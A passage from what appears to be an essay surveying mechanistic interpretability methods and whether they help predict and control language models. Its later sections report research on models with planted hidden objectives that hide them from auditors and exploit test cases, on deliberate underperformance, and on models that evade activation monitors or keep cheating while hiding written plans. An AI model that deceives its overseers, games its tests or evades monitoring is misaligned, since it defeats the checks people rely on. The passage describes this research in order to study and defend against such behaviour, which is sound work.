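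Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that other networks solve the same problem differently. They called the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it finds the midpoint between the two points instead of adding the angles. On the 12-hour clock, the pairs 9 and 5, 12 and 2, and 11 and 3 all add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible total has its own line, so the network can determine the answer from the line without multiplying sines and cosines.

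The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the totals differ. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles on which the numbers have different positions. Its scores still depend on how far apart the two numbers are, while an ideal Clock network's scores don't. Both kinds can answer every question correctly. Small changes to a network's design can switch it from one method to the other, and some networks use both.

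Modular addition is unusually easy to study because its mathematical structure is known, there are only 12,769 possible inputs, and a person can check the whole algorithm by hand. A researcher studying how a large language model answers a question about Dallas has none of these advantages.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a less compute-intensive way to look for intermediate steps in large models. Its Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation tends to make a model produce, immediately or later in the text. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of conscious access in the brain, but the paper's experiments concern only what the network does with these words.

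A slight change to an activation in a middle layer causes slight changes in the final layer, and a Jacobian is the table of those rates of change. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

Jℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. They averaged over positions and over 1,000 passages of text. To read an activation, they multiply it by Jℓ and apply the model's own final step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score.

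The averaging matters because a pattern for "spider" might push the model towards "eight" in a question about legs and towards "web" in a story. Across many texts, its most consistent effect should be making the word "spider" more likely. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to the middle layers. It works well in later layers but is less reliable in earlier ones, where the model represents things differently.

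Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" 0.5, they would become 0.5 and 5. After the swap, the model answered "6".

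They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping "ant" for "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This supports a real intermediate step, because the two swaps should work at about the same depth if the "ant" pattern simply contained a little of the pattern for "six".

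Gurnee and colleagues also wanted to know whether the lens captures the part of the activation that does the work. They estimated the pattern for each intermediate concept by another method, from the average activations on prompts that implied it. Then they divided each estimate into a part that a few lens patterns could express, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variation, and the rest. They swapped the parts separately on 90 questions:

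| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Lens patterns for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the estimate that lens patterns express | 61% |
| The rest of the estimate | 28% |
| The rest, while holding the concept's lens patterns at their original strengths | 6% |

A small part of the representation therefore had most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the rest works mainly by causing later layers to produce the lens patterns.

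The lens also gives an example of information that is present but not used. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens patterns. When asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens in both cases. A probe would have detected it each time without showing that only some of the tasks depended on it.

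In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens patterns at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice factual questions about as well as before. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, probably because the written steps replaced steps it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

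These results are strong evidence that some of the words in the lens are intermediate steps, but they don't show how the model computes those steps. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified what causes a concept to enter this set of patterns, so in Machamer's terms they have found some of the entities but few of the activities. For example, when the model works on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in that order. This suggests that the model adds, multiplies and adds again, but it doesn't show whether the model adds by rotating angles, looking up a table or doing something else.

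The lens can also miss concepts. It has one pattern for each item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea without a short name may not appear at all. It lists words without grammar, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess how they fit together. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and some lists from later layers also make no sense.

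The patterns are approximate, because an average rate of change is only a rough guide to what a network does in a particular case. Someone who only reads the lens can tolerate a few wrong words, but errors matter more in an intervention. If a lens pattern captures only part of a concept, removing it leaves the rest behind, and using a stronger intervention to compensate also amplifies whatever the pattern includes by mistake. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues swapped words such as "France" and "China" across 16 kinds of question. The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength, which also made the network's state less natural.

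Interventions are especially hard to interpret when the model writes at length. Removing the pattern for "fake" may stop a model from judging that a scenario is fake, or it may only stop the model from writing the word, which could change everything it writes afterwards. The lens is therefore more useful for forming hypotheses about what a model is computing than for confirming them.

### Descriptions in full sentences

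Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe activations in sentences instead of a list of words. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately. The trained autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

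Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two models could in principle develop a code that only they can interpret. The researchers discouraged this by first training them on ordinary summaries of text and then penalising large departures from that starting point. They also tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku 3.5 represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line of a couplet about a carrot. The new tool described a similar plan in Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse instead, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This steered the rhyme away from "rabbit" about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

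The descriptions can contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words is more likely to be true than one that appears only once.

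## How can a mechanistic explanation mislead?

Neuroscientists can't easily check their methods, because nobody knows the right answer for a real brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip. It ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

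Jonas and Kording treated the three games as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor and wire at every moment, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and no neuroscientist has data that complete.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. If removing a neuron abolished one behaviour and left others intact, a neuroscientist might conclude that the neuron is specialised for that behaviour. Jonas and Kording call the equivalent conclusion about the chip "grossly misleading", because its transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers, and none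 is specialised for a game such as Donkey Kong.

A shop till can fail in the same selective way. If the part that carries from pence to pounds breaks, the till will add up wrongly in a shop full of prices like £1.60 but correctly in one where everything costs a whole number of pounds, even though the part has nothing to do with what either shop sells.

Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light. Jonas and Kording picked out five of these and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. Another method tests whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results.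 But for the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Electrical engineering students learn a much better explanation of the chip. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, and a shortage of data can't have been the reason.

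Brain regions may be more specialised than parts of a chip. Jonas and Kording also simulated only the start of each game, which uses many parts of the chip at once. They acknowledge that removing transistors could have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. The researchers who found the clock algorithm for modular addition had this advantage, because their network did only modular addition.

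### A mechanism for which behaviour?

Also in 2017, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and four colleagues argued in "Neuroscience Needs Behavior" that neuroscientists should study behaviour carefully before they study the brain. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour, so a researcher who has described the behaviour badly may look for the wrong mechanism. Krakauer and his colleagues thought that powerful new tools for recording neurons and switching them on and off had encouraged their field to skip this step. Such tools can show that certain neurons are necessary for a behaviour, but not what those neurons compute.

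Krakauer's earlier work on Parkinson's disease, which makes people move slowly, is an example. In a 2007 experiment that involved no neural recording, Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer asked patients to reach for targets at particular speeds. The patients could move as fast and as accurately as healthy people, but they needed more attempts to produce the required number of fast movements. This suggests that the disease makes people less inclined to put effort into moving quickly, rather than unable to do so. A neuroscientist explaining the slowness would then need to look for what reduces this inclination, rather than for damage that limits speed.

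Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues make a similar case for neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025). They think contrasting behavioural and mechanistic research is misleading, because behavioural experiments reveal what needs explaining and provide clues to the mechanism, such as the cases where a model breaks down.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even a precise description of behaviour may fit more than one mechanism. Moore proved that no finite experiment on inputs and outputs can single out one machine. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether looking inside the machine solves this problem. They used networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, and trained them on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network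 in their main illustration has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It has only 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which to keep.

The researchers tried two strategies that people use on larger models. One is to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's answers by itself, then interpret its units as steps in an algorithm. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for units that correspond to its steps. For the match to pass, changing any step must affect the algorithm's answer in the same way that changing the corresponding units affects the network's.

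Neither strategy gave a unique result. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. When the researchers started with algorithms, they tried only two for XOR. Both passed perfectly, and each matched several different sets of units.

An even smaller network, built by hand, shows how this can happen. It has inputs x and y and three hidden units:

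- h1 = x + y
- h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)
- h3 = max(0, x + y − 1)

It outputs 1 if the score h1 − 2h2 − 2h3 is above 0.5, and otherwise 0.

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Deleting h3 leaves every answer unchanged, and so does deleting h2 instead. Two equally small circuits therefore compute XOR, one with h1 and h2 and the other with h1 and h3.

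Suppose a researcher settles on an explanation in terms of h1 and h2. The output might be 1 when h1 is on and h2 is off, or whenever h1 and h2 differ. Both rules fit all the inputs, because no input turns h2 on while h1 is off. The researcher can force the units into that state, and the resulting score of −2 favours the first rule. But since the state never occurs without intervention, the difference between the rules doesn't affect what the network normally does.

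Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If two units do the same job, it is sensible to conclude that both belong to the mechanism, like a neuron and its backup. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network. Their finding that two different algorithms passed is more worrying, because people usually want an explanation to identify the procedure a network follows.

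They suggest three responses. Researchers could accept several explanations, provided that each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people to change it. Researchers who want a unique explanation could adopt stricter criteria. The third option is to require an explanation to pass several complementary kinds of test. The first option would suit many practical purposes. However, it means judging a mechanism by prediction and control, which were Watson's and Skinner's goals, so a mechanist who accepts it gives up the claim to know how the system really works.

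### A swap that takes the wrong route

Copying activations from one run of a model into another is one of the stricter tests of a mechanistic explanation, but it can also mislead. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how the copied activations can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

For example, a network with three hidden units might take a number x as input and output the same number. Unit A equals x but is not connected to the output. Unit B is connected to the output but is always 0. Unit C equals x and is connected to the output. The output is 2B + C, so in normal use it comes entirely from C.

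A researcher runs the network on 5 and then on 1, and copies parts of the first run into the second. Copying A alone changes nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and copying B alone changes nothing because B is 0 in both runs. But the researcher might instead copy a pattern in which A and B rise together. The average of A and B is 2.5 in the first run and 0.5 in the second, so copying the pattern adds 2 to each. B is now 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

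The swap produces the answer from the first run by taking information from a unit that the network ignores and using it to drive a unit that is normally silent. The pattern therefore seems to carry the number to the output when it does not. This risk is greatest when a program searches all possible patterns for one that gives the desired answer.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They identified a pattern that seemed to control whether the model continued with "Mary" or "John". When they removed the part of this pattern that could not affect the output, most of the swap's effect disappeared. This shouldn't happen if the rest of the pattern carries the information by itself. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that some good explanations would fail this check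 too, so failing it is a reason to doubt an explanation but doesn't prove it wrong.

### Features that change and explanations that don't travel

The parts named in an explanation may depend on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same activations from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, changing only the autoencoders' random initial weights. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only around 30% were shared between runs. Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly on some practical tasks, but this instability matters even to someone who only wants an explanation.

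The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for. A small autoencoder might have one feature for Texas, while a larger one has separate features for Texan cities and Texan politics. Williams and colleagues argue that this is a problem only if we assume that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real mechanism, and different sets of features may likewise suit different purposes. This is a good answer when a researcher chooses the level of detail, but it is less reassuring when the features change with a random starting point, because nobody chose that starting point to suit a purpose.

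An explanation may also hold only for the prompts used to find it. In 2023 Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. They found attention heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer, and evidence that these heads represent an option's position in the list. But when they replaced the labels A to D with random letters, position explained only part of what the heads did. With the usual labels, the third option is always C, so the original questions could not distinguish the effect of position from that of the label.

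### Are the neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because a network's individual units, or neurons, seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

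Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped to find the original evidence but now thinks he misread it. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames flaws in InceptionV1's design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. In a version with the same size and training data but with design improvements developed for later networks, 99–100% of them were.

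Cammarata also did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main function and another 7% have two related functions, while 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata believes that many functions that seem unrelated developed from one another during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

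The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, the neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata accepts this and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives less favourable reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much.

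Later work supports part of the claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely when it responds to either the Gospels or a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The two subjects seem unrelated, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

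They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. The number of neurons is a serious obstacle to explanation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons at each layer and switching off the rest raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Although 320 neurons is very few for one layer, a model with 40 layers would still have 12,800 for each piece of text.

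inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grows about twentyfold. If this continues, explanations in terms of neurons will get longer as models grow, however readable each neuron is.

Each transistor in the 6502 chip is a switch, which is about as readable as a part can be. But a person who knew this about all 3,510 of them still wouldn't know how the chip runs Donkey Kong without understanding how they form adders and registers. Similarly, if Cammarata is right, a mechanist has a reliable list of a network's parts but must still work out how thousands of them together produce a lie or a proof. Cammarata admits that the essay is not a full solution and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Readable neurons would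 still be an advance, because a researcher could study parts of the network itself instead of depending on an autoencoder whose features may change when it is retrained.

### Testing a plausible story

People easily find a theme in a handful of examples, so an explanation needs to predict examples other than those that suggested it. A researcher can write a description of a neuron from one set of texts, give it to somebody who hasn't seen the neuron's activations, and ask them to predict when the neuron will respond to new texts. Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions in a similar way. They also use random directions as a baseline, which helps to show whether real neurons are easier to explain than arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

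Another useful control is to apply the same method to a network whose weights are still random. Sparse autoencoders can score well on the usual summary measures even for such networks, so a good score doesn't prove that the features reflect anything the network has learned. Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on systems whose workings are known, like their chip, before trusting them on a brain. A researcher can do this with a small network by setting its weights by hand and checking whether the method recovers the intended algorithm.

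An intervention is more useful when rival explanations predict different answers, as in the Dallas experiment. The evidence is even stronger if the altered activations stay within their normal range and the pathway the intervention acts through is also active without it.

An explanation is often best tested on inputs for which it predicts failure. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by finding the name that appears twice and giving the other one. In 2024 Jatin Nainani and colleagues tried sentences in which both names appear twice, where this procedure should fail. The model still did well, and so did the circuit that Wang's group had identified. Wang's group had found the right parts, but their account of what those parts do was incomplete, and testing only the original kind of sentence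 could not have shown this.

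## Does knowledge of the inside improve prediction and control?

A mechanistic explanation can be correct and still be of little use for predicting or changing a model's behaviour, if testing the model or rewording its prompt works just as well. To find out whether an explanation adds anything, researchers need to give an internal method and the best behavioural method the same task. In the comparisons published since 2025, internal methods did well at predicting errors on unfamiliar kinds of question. Their results in finding hidden faults were mixed, and prompting usually controlled behaviour better.

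### Predicting which answers will be wrong

A model that answers questions correctly in a test may get them wrong when their form changes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers would be wrong on five tasks, mainly studying a Llama model with 8 billion weights. One task is to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A model can do this by checking the price against each limit and answering yes if the price passes both checks. The researchers located the activations that carry the results of these checks.

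To predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly, they copy one of these results from the new question into several old questions that the model got right. Suppose the new question is whether $12 lies between $5 and $10. $12 is above the upper limit, so copying the result of that check into a question about $7 should change the answer from yes to no. If copying nearly always has the predicted effect, the model has probably done the check properly, and its answer to the new question is probably correct.

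The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence (the probability it gives its own answer) and with an ordinary probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Questions | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Copying results |
|---|---|---|---|
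| Price limits, usual form | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Price limits, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name, usual form | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| The same, with names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, usual form | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| The same, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The copying method did best in eight of the ten tests with altered questions, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The probe also used activations and was the best of the three on ordinary price questions, but it did badly when the currency format changed. The researchers therefore needed to know which activations the model uses to reach its answer, as well as have access to them. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports a similar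 failure from a small pilot on one of Google's Gemma models, where a probe's accuracy fell to chance on unfamiliar questions while behavioural measures still predicted well.

Huang and colleagues beat a behavioural method, since confidence needs only the model's outputs, but it may not be the best one. Copying results into many old questions means running the model many times. Someone could use the same amount of computation to ask the new question in many different wordings and check whether the answers agree. The copying method also depends on knowing the mechanism. On the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, the researchers knew little about how the model answers beyond the multiple-choice format, and their advantage was small.

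Internal evidence can also predict behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the other also requires proper nesting, meaning that no bracket closes before it opens. All the models classified ordinary strings with at least 99% accuracy, but they disagreed about strings such as "))((", which satisfy only the first rule.

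Li and colleagues looked for signs of the rule in how the models processed ordinary strings. In some models, an attention head distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. These models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. To test whether the models needed these attention patterns, the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but models with the more common type got better. Heads of the more common type had therefore been interfering with the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it.

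Anyone who had thought of the two rules could have shown a model "))((" and read its answer, which is quicker and more reliable than studying its attention. Li and colleagues also needed the models' answers to such strings to learn which patterns go with which rule. An internal sign would be most valuable when the crucial input can't be tried in advance, but nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large commercial model to learn what its internal signs predict. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests a more practical combination, in which researchers use an interpretation to predict where a model should fail and then test it there.

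Prediction is harder with larger models and harder tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the organisers' trials on a model with 8 billion weights, a simple probe was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69%. Both figures have wide margins of error and are only starting points for the competitors.

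### Looking for a planted fault

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden fault into a model and other groups try to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it. Some of the successful teams made good use of sparse autoencoders, but searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute. The game therefore shows that more access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from examining the model's internals.

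In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured each tool's contribution separately with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, that could repeat the same audit many times. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to confess it. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses at the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

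The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. The best tools were behavioural and used a second AI model to write many varied prompts that took the target out of its usual role as an assistant. Success rose to 58.0% when the target had to continue raw text, and to 53.2% when it had to write the user's side of a conversation. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator used this as a clue. The investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of two such models with this tool, while none of the internal tools helped.

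The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders, steering and a language model trained to describe another model's activations. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most strongly not to confess. Steering towards honesty was the most harmful, with an overall success rate of 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

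Part of the trouble was that the investigator made poor use of the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing special code for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats used in programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The behavioural tools had the same problem, and did no better than chat, unless the second AI model wrote the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the output of the internal tools to make it easier to use, but a better investigator might still get much more from those tools.

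The researchers also note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so internal tools may find planted faults more easily than faults that arise in ordinary training. This should have helped the internal tools, which makes their results more disappointing.

Behavioural audits have failed too. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game from 2025 in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. A capable model imitating a weak one can give the same answers as a weak model. The probe that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents is the best example so far of an internal method succeeding where behavioural ones had failed, although it too only had to find a planted fault.

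### Steering against prompting

A common way to steer a model is to record its activations on texts that contain some concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and on texts that don't. If h₊ and h₋ are the averages of the two sets, the researcher changes each activation h to

h + α(h₊ − h₋)

where α sets the strength. Asking the model to mention the bridge is much simpler, so steering needs to offer something that a request doesn't.

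*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of internal methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two small Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each task. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and one that includes the concept perfectly in fluent text but ignores the instruction scores 0. This matters because strong steering can easily make a model write about the concept instead of answering the question.

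For steering, prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. Wu and colleagues' own new method was competitive with both, but sparse autoencoders were not. For detecting a concept in a text, simple methods that used activations, including the difference between two averages, did best, and sparse autoencoders again fell behind. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues instead that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

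Prompting probably compares better with steering as models get larger. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) reports that steering controlled the topic, tone or reading level of a summary more strongly than prompting did on small models, but the two were about equal on larger ones. Prompting also had almost no effect on the quality of the text. Larger models follow instructions better, so steering has less to add.

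Steering is also unreliable from one case to the next. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the prompts used to calculate the pattern. All seven worked on average, but each often pushed individual answers in the wrong direction. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired activations all pointed roughly the same way. Researchers can check this in advance, so in this case knowledge of the inside helps predict when steering will fail.

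Steering has a clearer advantage when a model has reason to disbelieve its prompt. A tester can tell a model that a scenario is real, but a model that recognises tests may treat the statement as part of the test. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without having to convince the model that a scenario was real.

### What happened to sparse autoencoders

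In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that classifiers built from a few readable sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes on raw activations. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had expected the readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data. Linear probes also need much less computation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines achieved similar results to sparse autoencoders on some other jobs where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting badly labelled data.

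These results are evidence against one method of studying a model's internals, not against studying internals in general, because a linear probe also reads activations. They do weaken the argument that breaking activations into readable parts must be useful in practice. Google DeepMind's team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In one case, the autoencoders revealed features that respond to whether a model knows anything about a person or place. But the team thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to collect examples of it and train a probe.

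### Training on internal signals

Developers can't always add the training case that would rule out an unwanted solution. For instance, if every example contains some sign that the model is in training, the model can learn to behave well only when that sign is present. Helena Casademunt, Caden Juang and colleagues therefore tried to control what a model learns without changing the data. They found the activation pattern for an unwanted concept and removed it throughout fine-tuning, so that the model could not use the concept to get its reward. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the method can prevent emergent misalignment.

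In the two-weight network that rates programs, x1 (whether a program solves the problem) and x2 (whether it passes the tests) always agree during training. If the developer sets x2 to zero inside the network while it trains, only w1 can reduce the error, so w1 rises to 1 and w2 stays where it started. If both weights start at 0, the trained network gives a score of 0, instead of 0.5, to a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. But if w2 starts at 0.6, it stays there, because removing a concept prevents the model from learning to rely on it but doesn't undo existing reliance.

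Real networks rarely represent an unwanted concept with a number used for nothing else. When the concept overlaps with what a model needs for its task, blocking it can disrupt both. In Nadaf's experiment, for example, blocking a pattern prevented misalignment but also stopped the model from learning its task.

A developer could also make an internal signal part of the reward, for example by subtracting points whenever a probe for deception gives a high reading. The model may then learn to lower the probe's reading while still deceiving people. Suppose a later layer produces a lie whenever the sum of two activations is above 1, and the probe reads only the first activation. Training can change the activations from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The probe's reading falls from 2 to 0, but the model still lies because the sum is still 2.

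Networks have enough spare capacity for this to be a practical problem. In 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that made models give harmful answers while their activations looked harmless to a monitor. In some cases the monitor went from catching 100% of harmful answers to catching none, and the attacks still worked 90% of the time. These attacks changed only the inputs. Training changes the weights, so it can rearrange activations far more than a choice of prompt can. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar effect in 2025 with written reasoning. When they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat, it eventually stopped writing them down but continued to cheat.

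Behavioural tests have the same weakness, because a model can learn to pass any test that it trains on. But an internal signal is valuable mainly as an independent check on behaviour, and training against the signal destroys that independence. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some probes out of training and using them only to inspect the trained model. Training several models and keeping the one with the lowest reading is also safer than adjusting every weight to lower the reading, because choosing among a few models optimises much less strongly against the signal.

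### How much of a model should researchers try to understand?

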